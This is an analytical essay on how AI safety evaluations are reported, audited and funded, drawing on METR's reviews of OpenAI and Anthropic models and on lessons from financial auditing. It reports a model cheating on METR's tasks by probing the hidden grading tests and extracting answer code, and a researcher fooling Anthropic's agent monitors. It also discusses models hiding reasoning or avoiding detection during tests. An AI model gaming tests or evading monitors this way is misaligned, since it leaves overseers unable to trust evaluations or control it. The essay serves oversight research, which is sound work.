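| Uncertainty and sensitivity | The developer gives margins of error, and other test conditions if it tried any | The evaluator gives enough detail for readers to interpret the results |
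| Thresholds come before results | The developer states whether they did | Not among the main points |
| Gaps are clear | The developer gives the limits of each test, but no list of untested risks | The evaluator states where its access fell short |
| Verified and trusted claims are separate | An outsider vouches for sensitive details only | Not among the main points |

An evaluator could follow both standards and still choose a test that measures the wrong thing, and an adviser could still base too strong a recommendation on a carefully reported score.

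### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR used a set of software tasks to try to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

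METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second range is more than five years of full-time work. The first range looks much more credible, but it stops at 40 hours, so a reader who saw only that row would not know that another scoring rule gives 71 hours. Statistical margins do not cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scoring rule.

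Each of the three methods has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success exaggerates the model's ability to do the work, though finding exploits is also a skill, and it matters to anyone worried about AI systems escaping control. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement.

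Suppose a developer has promised stronger security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. An adviser could not honestly say whether Sol has crossed that threshold, because only two of the three methods put it above. The best advice would be to apply the stronger security until there is better evidence, or to hold the model back if the security is not ready. The adviser could also recommend fixing the bugs, stating more clearly what the tasks forbid and running the test again. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the new results might be quite different.

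The evidence for a recommendation about the cheating itself is much stronger. METR saw Sol cheat, and how METR scored those attempts doesn't change that, so an adviser could confidently tell the developer to monitor Sol for cheating in ordinary use.

METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so it is wrong to cite the 11.3 hours as the reason for its conclusion. The judgment is sensible, because a horizon of 270 hours would have been an extraordinary jump. But a trend is poor evidence against a sudden break in that trend, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, whose model was being assessed.

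METR also found the misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed such incidents and told METR about them, which suggested that it would notice worse ones. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. These views are consistent, but they make it hard to decide in advance what would count as a bad result, since either more or less misbehaviour could be a warning. METR argues that a test before release cannot settle the matter and that assessors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

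### A conclusion that depends on trust

In 2025, METR had some access to internal information when it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report argued that the risk was very low, relying on three main claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

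METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the report's conclusion, agreed with its first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. The review's executive summary calls the risk "low", while its detailed findings agree with "very low". Anthropic dealt with many of METR's objections during the review, and the number of significant objections fell from six to three.

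METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal certain abilities and that METR knew of any special tools the model needed to perform at its best. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and also let METR contact other staff privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure of the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

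One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be wrong, or at least too confident. Models like Opus 4 write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may learn to hide them instead of giving them up. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

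Anthropic behaved well here, but good faith isn't enough, because an honest company can be wrong about its own training. METR asked for more detail on five subjects, and the answer changed on one of them. Nobody knows how many of the other answers would have changed if METR had been able to examine them as closely. A dishonest company could have given false answers with little risk that a single interview would expose them.

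METR's conclusion that the risk is very low therefore depends on Anthropic's important answers being accurate. But the three claims depend on those answers to different degrees. METR had its own evidence that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were unreliable at long tasks, because it had already measured their time horizons. It had to rely much more on Anthropic for what had happened in training, where it also thought the report might be overconfident. METR still considered the risk low, partly because of the models' limited abilities.

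The conclusion would probably hold for these models even if a few answers were wrong, but that would not be true of a much more capable model. Once a model can reliably do long and complex tasks, the case for its safety has to rest on its goals and whether it can hide them, and outsiders now know little about either except what the developer tells them.

Asking the company more questions helps somewhat. METR (2026) got answers to more than two dozen questions in its later review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. But reviewers still have to trust the company's answers. Checking a random sample of them against training records would be more useful, because the company would not know in advance which ones the reviewers would pick.

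### Is the science ready for standards?

It may be too early to set any standards if nobody yet knows how to test these systems well. The researchers NPR interviewed in September 2026 did not oppose standards, but their remarks support this objection. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI, and that testing a whole system or a group of agents introduces many more sources of variation. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, said it was hard to know at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient.

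Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a quote published by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that testers are losing the ability to evaluate how the models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

A regulator that made today's best test compulsory could do harm, partly because developers might train their models to pass it. NIST has tried to avoid this problem in its plans for a standard on AI testing. It does not expect to prescribe any methods, because they are changing so quickly, and proposes a general framework to help organisations design suitable tests.

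However, a rule about reporting does not depend on knowing which test is best. Evaluators who disagree about methods can still state which version of a model they tested, how many attempts it had and how they scored cheating. METR had no robust measurement of Sol, but it could publish all three figures so that readers could see why. McCaslin and colleagues note that medicine has benefited from CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Good reports can also help the science mature, because researchers can't work out why two evaluators got different results unless both describe what they did.

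This reply is convincing for four of the six requirements, because reporting uncertainty, setting thresholds in advance, listing gaps and admitting what one took on trust require no scientific advance. It is less convincing for the other two, because whether a test fits the threat model and whether the elicitation was good enough are still matters of judgment, and a reporting rule can only expose that judgment to criticism.

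Even a reporting standard reflects somebody's view of what can go wrong. None of STREAM's 28 criteria specifically covers whether the model recognised the test as a test. Yet one of METR's significant objections to Anthropic's pilot report was that such recognition might have affected the results more than Anthropic claimed. A developer could follow STREAM closely and still leave out the fact that would most change a reader's mind. McCaslin and colleagues expect to update STREAM and will probably need to do so often.

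The science is also less uniform than the objection implies, since evaluators can be confident about some findings while still unsure how to measure other things. Mallen, for example, told NPR there was now fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems game their tasks, they are not pursuing a very long-term goal beyond the task.

Governments are already writing down what evaluators agree on. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for third-party evaluators. The network grew out of a group of government safety institutes and now concentrates on the science of evaluation. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" on automated tests after the network met industry representatives in December 2025.

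Regulators could reasonably make the reporting rules compulsory first and let developers choose their tests, although a developer could then comply by describing a poor test in detail.

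## Why advising and auditing the same firm conflict

A rule that makes developers describe their tests helps only if somebody competent reads the descriptions and objects to the poor ones. The people best able to do that have often advised on the tests. Suppose an adviser tells the developer in the biological example to replace its textbook questions with failed experiments. The developer takes the advice and a year later hires the same adviser to audit its assessment of biological risk.

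The argument against this arrangement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An adviser has a stake in people judging its advice to be sound.
2. An audit must be free to find the advice unsound.
3. A stake of this kind biases even honest judgement.
4. Therefore, one organisation should not both advise and audit one firm on one matter.

The adviser may still audit another developer, or audit this developer's protection against theft if it gave no advice on that. The conflict can arise even when the adviser is honest. It presumably recommended failed experiments because it believed in them, so it may be slow to notice that the new questions leave out photographs.

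The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the three premises, because someone could accept them all and still prefer a biased expert to an unbiased amateur. The argument also needs the premise that the bias does more harm than the expertise does good, which is the hardest premise to defend in a field with so few experts.

### The threats that accountants recognise

Accountants have dealt with this problem for decades. Their international code of ethics lists five threats to an accountant's objectivity, and each has a counterpart in AI.

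| Threat | Meaning in accounting | Form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The accountant fails to question earlier work by the same firm | An assessor judges a test, threshold or policy that it helped to design |
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the accountant's judgement | An assessor wants to keep its access, its reputation or its next contract |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic | An assessor's staff work inside a developer or talk to its researchers every day |
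| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's position and loses objectivity | An assessor has defended a developer's policy in public or before a regulator |
| Intimidation | Pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | A developer can cut off an assessor's access or block its report |

Of the five threats to independence, only self-review depends on earlier advice. An assessor that has never advised anyone can still face the other four, though advising a firm usually brings the two organisations closer and gives the adviser more to lose.

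The threats do not always lead to a soft verdict. In June 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR also offered the reassurance that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately. An outsider could not have discovered the weakness, but outsiders also can't tell whether weeks of working alongside Anthropic's staff made the reassurance more favorable, and that doubt is a drawback of the arrangement.

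Under the accountants' rules, calling the work something other than an audit would not avoid these threats. ICAEW (2026), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires independence for audits, reviews and other assurance work. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code (IESBA, 2025) has one set of independence standards for audits and reviews and another for other assurance work. METR calls its work on Anthropic's reports a review, which readers also rely on.

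ICAEW requires accountants to address any threat above an acceptable level, but it does not ban everything that creates one. Accountants can, for example, apply safeguards that effectively reduce the threat to that level. AI assessors would have to agree on what level is acceptable before they could adopt this approach.

### Objections to the premises

The conflict is weaker when the advice is public and general, like METR's template for a safety framework. If a developer copies the template and something goes wrong, METR can reply that it had called the text inadequate, or that the developer applied it badly. An audit that finds fault would therefore do METR little harm. An adviser that wrote the faulty passage for one client has no such excuse. Even with general advice, an organisation known for an idea has something to lose if the idea fails.

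The stake can also make an adviser too harsh. METR advised OpenAI to share its biological thresholds for gpt-oss, and OpenAI declined. If a later OpenAI model caused harm, METR would have a motive to blame secret thresholds, whether or not they contributed.

Some assessors take no money from developers, which removes the most obvious motive for leniency. But they still need access to do their work, and a developer can refuse it next time. They also depend on their reputation with donors, governments and recruits, which a mistake in their past advice would damage even if the advice was unpaid. Working unpaid therefore reduces the self-interest threat much more than the self-review threat, which arises when assessors judge work that followed their own advice.

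Another objection is that many audits would not involve reviewing the advice. For example, an auditor can check whether the version that scored 62 is the version on sale without judging the hundred questions. A former adviser might even do this faster than someone new to the firm.

That is right about versions, dates and logs, but it works less well for the vague phrases, such as "as appropriate", that Stelling and colleagues found in most policies. Auditing whether a company paused when appropriate requires somebody to decide when a pause would have been appropriate. An auditor who helped write the phrase also has to judge whether their own wording was too loose. And if a company follows a bad policy perfectly, an auditor who co-wrote the policy is less likely than someone else to say that it is bad.

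The third premise is a psychological claim with some evidence behind it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that bias usually involves no intent to deceive. In their experiments, professional auditors were more likely to approve ambiguous accounting when they imagined that the company had hired them. The experiments used invented cases and tested the effect of having a client, not the effect of having given advice.

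Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provides an example from AI, though it involves a developer's staff, not an adviser. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it objected that people may feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than in a survey. Because Anthropic followed up only with the people who gave worrying answers, it could correct only overestimates of the model's ability.

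The survey had another fault of this kind. Its most reassuring answer was that replacement was unlikely, meaning a probability below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. Honest people can design such a survey, but if they expect a reassuring result, they may not notice that the survey cannot support one.

The strongest objection is that if only a handful of organisations can assess loss of control, barring each one from auditing firms it has advised could leave some firms with an inexperienced auditor or none. The same few organisations are involved in much of this work. A paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes independence rules for AI auditors, and eight of its 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI or Transluce, all of which could plausibly do the auditing. Even METR lacked the expertise in weapons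 and cybersecurity to examine closely whether automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other sciences.

The shortage is a good reason to tolerate some overlap for now, but it is uneven. Several organisations can judge a biological test, so a developer with a biosecurity adviser could find a different biosecurity auditor. A former adviser can also explain its reasoning to the auditor, who then has most of the adviser's knowledge but still decides the verdict independently. The argument from scarcity is most convincing for loss of control, but the methods there are also the least settled, so an auditor has to use more personal judgement and any bias can affect the result more.

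### Evidence from financial auditing

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after overstating its profits, is the best-known failure of an auditor that was also a consultant. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other services. The Powers report (2002), an inquiry commissioned by Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on deals with partnerships that made Enron's accounts look healthier, and had then audited those accounts.

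The $5.7 million is the most relevant figure for AI, because an assessor could easily help design a safeguard and then have to judge the report that relies on it. The $52 million total has no close equivalent, since assessors such as METR take no fees from developers. Enron is still weak evidence that consulting causes bad audits, because it is one case and Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose even if it had never sold advice.

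The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, was already worried before the collapse. In its 2000 *Final Rule* on auditor independence, the SEC warned that accounting firms had woven "an increasingly complex web of business and financial relationships with their audit clients". The rule required companies to publish what they paid their auditors for work other than auditing.

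After Enron, Congress tightened restrictions on auditors through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. The Act gave the SEC until 26 January 2003 to adopt rules banning auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit. Most of the banned services have a rough equivalent in AI.

| Banned for a company's auditor | Rough equivalent for an AI assessor |
|---|---|
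| Keeping the company's books | Writing the developer's risk report |
| Designing its financial information systems | Building the tests or monitoring that the report relies on |
| Valuing its assets | Supplying the probabilities and damage estimates in its risk model |
| Running its internal audit | Running its internal safety review |
| Acting as its management | Setting its thresholds or deciding on a release |
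| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Defending its framework before a regulator |

The list also covers actuarial work and investment services, which have no obvious counterpart. Auditors may still sell a client other services, including tax advice, if the board members who oversee the accounts approve in advance and the company tells its shareholders.

In practice, the Act lets auditors point out weaknesses and suggest improvements, but not build what they will later audit. For AI, this distinction is more useful than one between auditing and advice in general. Under a similar rule, METR's recommendations on gpt-oss would probably be acceptable, because OpenAI's researchers decided what to do and did the work. Writing part of a client's framework would be much harder to defend.

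Financial auditors judge accounts against standards that others wrote, but AI assessors such as METR and SecureBio have helped write the standards for their own field. A ban on services to clients would not change that.

Once companies had to publish their auditors' fees, researchers could test whether consulting went together with worse audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to narrowly meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can use to shift profit between years. Fees for the audit itself showed the opposite pattern, so payment alone did not seem to be the problem.

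DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) used a different measure in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* They examined whether auditors of companies in financial distress had warned that the company might not survive, a warning that struggling clients don't want published. They found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to give this warning. They attributed this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by protecting a client.

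The results may be compatible. If an auditor fails to warn about a company that then goes bankrupt, the mistake is obvious, whereas a generous estimate is a matter of opinion and may never attract attention. A conflict of interest would plausibly affect the estimates more than the warnings. But both studies found only correlations, and a fast-growing company might both buy more consulting and make larger estimates without either causing the other.

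AI risk assessment looks much more like the estimates. An assessor that wrongly agrees that a risk is "very low" will probably never find out, because a risk can be far too high and still cause no disaster in a given year. Assessors are also less likely to be sued than auditors of public companies. The study that found a problem therefore applies better to AI risk assessment than the study that found none.

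Neither study transfers very far to AI assessment, because both measured fees and didn't examine whether the consultants had worked on the same matters that the auditors later reviewed. They therefore provide much more evidence about self-interest than about self-review, which is the bigger concern for AI assessors who work unpaid.

### METR and Anthropic's reports

METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, and in 2026 it reviewed part of a risk report of the kind that Anthropic's own scaling policy now promises. The review overlapped only slightly with METR's earlier proposal, because METR could judge whether the risk from automated research was very low without judging scaling policies. It also found the report's evidence inadequate, and having proposed scaling policies gave it no reason to avoid that finding. The remaining worry is that a reviewer without this history might have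 asked questions that METR didn't, such as whether a company can usefully assess itself against its own policy at all.

METR's more specific advice creates a stronger conflict. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, and that it use several different AI models to check its training tasks for bad incentives. If Anthropic does these things and cites them in its next report as reasons to think the risk is low, METR will have to judge measures that it recommended. METR might still do this well, and its researcher's success in fooling the monitors suggests that it would try, but it would have a stake in the result.

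This has already happened on a small scale in METR's review of the February 2026 report. METR began the review on 6 March, then sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions, the original and one that takes into account Anthropic's expected changes. METR published both in May and recommends that readers use the original.

The updated version drops two of METR's objections. The significant one concerned the survey of 16 employees. One of the five whom Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so it was inaccurate to say that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR suggested a more accurate sentence. The minor objection was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the report left out the word "modest".

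As a result, the original version finds a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the updated one finds none. METR approved corrections that it had asked for but had not yet seen in the public report. It said so openly and promised a further review if the public text contained other changes that affected its opinion.

These corrections are a minor concern. Financial auditors also ask clients to correct errors and then approve the corrected accounts, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, as long as the companies don't gain undue influence over the conclusions. Neither correction affected METR's main finding. In both versions, METR agrees that the risk is very low but says that Anthropic's evidence does not establish this.

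METR published both versions, so readers can see which objections are missing from the final one and judge whether they should have been removed. The two organisations had already exchanged a list of disagreements and a draft before the original version, so it doesn't fully capture METR's first reaction, but it gives outsiders much more information than they usually get.

The earlier sabotage review changed more. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and finished an updated review the next day. The update drops two significant objections and six minor ones, and METR describes its changes as mostly subtractive. One of the dropped significant objections was that Anthropic should state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as testable claims. METR still criticizes the shortage of testable predictions in the updated review,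 so the revision had not fully satisfied METR.

A reviewer can be expected to drop objections as a developer improves its report. This is likely to happen even if the report does not improve much, because the developer has good reason to answer objections and little reason to raise new ones. METR had criticised Anthropic's survey for following up only on worrying answers, and correspondence about a draft can be skewed in a similar way. The skew is not complete, since in the same review Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others.

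METR's agreement with Anthropic about automated research raises another self-review question. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a field of research. An organisation that relies on its own earlier tests has a reason not to look for faults in them. The reliance seems harmless here, since months of public use supported the same conclusion, but no such evidence exists for a model that a company uses only internally.

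### SaferAI's rating of G42

SaferAI rated G42's safety framework after helping to write it. Stelling and colleagues gave it 24%, a low mark but the third-highest of the twelve, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. That put G42, a much less prominent company, above two of the leading developers, Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%).

Much of that rank comes from one of the four parts of the rating.

| Part of the rating | G42 | Median | G42's rank out of 12 |
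|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% | 6th |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% | 6th |
| Risk treatment | 24% | 21% | 5th |
| Risk governance | 38% | 20% | 2nd |

Averaging only the first three parts would put G42 fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. That is not evidence of favouritism, because a company can write down who is responsible for what more easily than it can solve open technical problems. Stelling and colleagues also note that good governance practices already exist in other industries.

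They also disclosed the connection in notes attached to the list of companies and to the results. They describe the same procedure for all twelve companies, in which two researchers gave the first scores and two more reviewed them. They published the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so anyone who suspects that SaferAI favored G42 can score G42's framework again and compare.

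Disclosure does less to address a subtler problem with the criteria, which SaferAI took from its own risk management framework, published in the same month as G42's. Even if every score is fair, a policy written with SaferAI's help is more likely to contain what SaferAI looks for, so the ranking may partly measure how closely each company agrees with SaferAI. Other raters already disagree with some of the results. AI Lab Watch, for example, gives Meta 5%, and Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on written commitments.

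Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write the rating and also led the paper that its criteria come from. SaferAI could have asked an outsider to score G42 or left the company out of the ranking. Either option would have had little downside, since the other eleven scores would have been just as informative.

A rating based on public documents is also not an audit. The conflict would be much more serious if G42 chose SaferAI or METR to carry out the annual external reviews it has promised. Both helped to shape the framework, so the reviewer would be interpreting wording it had helped to shape, for a company it had advised, and all three premises would fully apply.

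### METR as adviser to a regulator

METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office, a regulator, on loss of control, and it also assesses AI companies. The argument as stated does not cover this arrangement, because it concerns advising and auditing the same firm. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which fall under the AI Act when they offer their most capable models in Europe.

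Much the same argument applies to advising the Office. METR has a stake in the methods it recommends, and it may later have to judge whether a company's use of them has produced a reliable answer. If the method itself is at fault, METR would be well placed to find out but would have a reason not to. METR's evaluation work could also bias its advice. If the Office asked what an adequate outside evaluation of loss of control looks like, a demanding answer would favour organisations that do such evaluations, including METR, and an answer modelled on METR's past work would make that work look adequate.

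Confidential information creates another difficulty. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. It may have learned something about hidden reasoning or weak monitoring that the Office would want to know but that METR cannot freely share. Developers may also tell METR less if they believe the information will shape the rules they have to follow.

These problems are less serious than an adviser auditing its own client. METR's advice to the Office would apply to every developer, so it gives METR no particular reason to protect one of them. The Office can also compare that advice with the views of its other contractors, and it benefits from an adviser that has seen how companies work from the inside. The arrangement would become hard to defend if the Office asked METR how much weight to give METR's own report on a company, because the Office would then have no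 independent view of either the company or the report.

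## Payment, donors and staff ties

METR gets most of its money from donors, and its contract with the AI Office is a small exception. It takes no money from the companies it assesses. Apollo Research, which tests the same companies' models for scheming, usually charges for its work. Both organisations have published their funding rules.

### What each organisation refuses

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. These include its reviews of Anthropic's reports and its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Its advice to developers is presumably also unpaid, because METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies.

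METR also refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. Wealthy people often give through charitable funds that pay out on their instructions, and the words "at the direction of" rule out gifts that employees make this way.

METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. One reason to accept such donations is that an employee who gives money to METR probably wants it to find problems. But employees may hold much of their wealth in company shares, and an assessor that got 49% of its income from them would struggle to convince people that it was independent.

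In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says that evaluators should be fairly paid. Apollo wants evaluation to develop like larger, well-established industries, and it generally asks for a fee at market value. It thinks other mechanisms may be promising once the field is more mature.

| Question | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | None | Generally a fair market fee, never dependent on the outcome |
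| Other money from developers | None | No grants or investments outside the contract |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refused | Not mentioned in its published norms |
| Free use of models | Accepted and disclosed | Not mentioned in its published norms |
| Staff with a conflict of interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Removes anyone with a financial interest from that evaluation |

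Under its rules, Apollo would turn down a developer's offer of $500,000 for a test and another $500,000 if the model passes. Its rule against outside grants also stops a developer from rewarding a lenient report with money for an unrelated project. However, these rules don't prevent a developer that dislikes a report from hiring a different evaluator the next year.

The rule against grants and investments also doesn't mention other commercial work. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR reported that Accenture already helps another part of Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Even if Accenture charges a fixed fee for the evaluation, it could lose other business if its findings discouraged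 customers from buying Anthropic's products. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover everything the assessor sells to the developer, including advice.

Evidence from financial auditing is divided on whether fees alone do harm. Bazerman and colleagues' experiments with imagined clients support METR's policy, while Frankel and colleagues' results on audit fees support Apollo's. The experiments seem more relevant to AI, because laws and professional rules help keep paid financial auditors honest, and AI assessors mostly work without them.

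### Free use of models

Although METR refuses money from AI companies, it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are short pieces of text, which AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have provided access and tokens, and *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds xAI. The earlier *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* mentions credits for computing power from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

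Free tokens for an evaluation are easy to defend, because testing a model requires running it, and if the developer charged for this, METR's donors would be paying to have the developer's product inspected. Free tokens are harder to defend when METR's programmers use them to write METR's own software, because the developer is then giving METR something it would otherwise have to buy.

In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that free computing and its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

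METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

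Some of these choices are reasonable by themselves, since nobody should publish a claim they can't defend, but it is unclear whether METR would have held a flattering claim to the same standard. Avoiding comparisons between companies is harder to justify, because a regulator with limited staff would want to know which one to look at first. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because METR described them. But METR made them without receiving any fees, so the need for access can evidently make an assessor more accommodating even when it isn't being paid.

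A commenter on the report's summary wrote more bluntly that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring of 2026. It may be less true since the autumn, when several developers publicly promised to use outside assessors, because they now need someone to accept the job.

METR could reduce the problem by paying the normal price for the tokens it uses in engineering. It could also publish the value of the free tokens it gets from each company, so readers could judge how large the benefit is.

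### An assessor with three clients

A made-up example shows how the two policies differ when a developer stops working with an assessor. Two assessors each spend $6 million a year, have $3 million in reserve and work with developers A, B and C.

The first assessor charges A $3 million a year, B $2 million and C $1 million. The second gets $6 million a year from donors, half of it from one foundation. It also receives free tokens worth $600,000 from A, $400,000 from B and $200,000 from C.

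| Event | Assessor that charges fees | Assessor that relies on donors |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A ends the relationship | Loses $3 million a year, so the reserve lasts one year | Has to buy $600,000 of tokens a year, so the reserve lasts five years |
| The largest donor leaves | Not affected | Loses $3 million a year, so the reserve lasts one year |

A has power over the first assessor long before A leaves. If a harsh report would create a 20% chance of losing A, the expected cost of publishing it is $600,000 a year for the assessor that charges fees and $120,000 a year for the one that relies on donors. Apollo's ban on fees that depend on the outcome would not change the $600,000 figure, because that money would come from future contracts.

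Both assessors would also lose access to A's unreleased models and internal records, which they can't get from anyone else. If the second assessor's donors support it mainly because it has this kind of access to leading developers, some of them may stop giving too, and it could lose much more than $600,000.

Spreading the fees more evenly helps the first assessor somewhat. With three clients paying $2 million each, losing one costs it a third of its income instead of half. A rule that no client may provide more than 15% of income would require at least seven paying clients. That would be difficult for an assessor that works only on the most advanced models, but easier for one that also tests ordinary business software.

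The foundation in the example has as much power over the second assessor as A has over the first, but it may want something different. A donor who worries about AI risk might be disappointed by a reassuring report, so dependence on donors could make an assessor too alarmed. Curi reported that critics attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, and those critics may have this bias in mind. METR twice agreed with Anthropic that a risk was very low, which doesn't fit the suspicion very well. Still, a donor can influence an assessor without asking for anything, because the assessor can usually guess what its donors hope to read.

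METR names more than a dozen sources of donations, including The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The same page gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether METR could easily do without any one of them. Its rule on gifts, as stated there, covers employees but not investors, so someone who owned a large stake in a developer without working for it could apparently still donate.

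### How much money there is

METR received contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026: capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than five times its contributions for all of 2024. The comparison probably exaggerates METR's growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

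The new money should make METR less dependent on any single donor and help it pay for its own tokens. But METR can't use it to buy access to unreleased models, and if METR hires many more people, it will have to raise similar sums again when the commitments run out.

Investors have also become interested in evaluation. Vals AI uses private test sets to test models on professional work in fields such as law, finance and medicine. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blog posts. In *Series A* (2026), Vals co-founder Rayan Krishnan argues that the world has invested trillions in generating intelligence and comparatively little in measuring it.

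Businesses use Vals' results to choose between models. An evaluator paid by such customers would have a better incentive than one paid by developers, because a law firm that picks the wrong model suffers for it and will stop trusting the evaluator. This incentive works much less well for severe risks. A law firm has little reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, since the victims would mostly be other people. Vals has added tests of risks such as cyberattacks, but someone other than the ordinary customer may have to pay for such tests.

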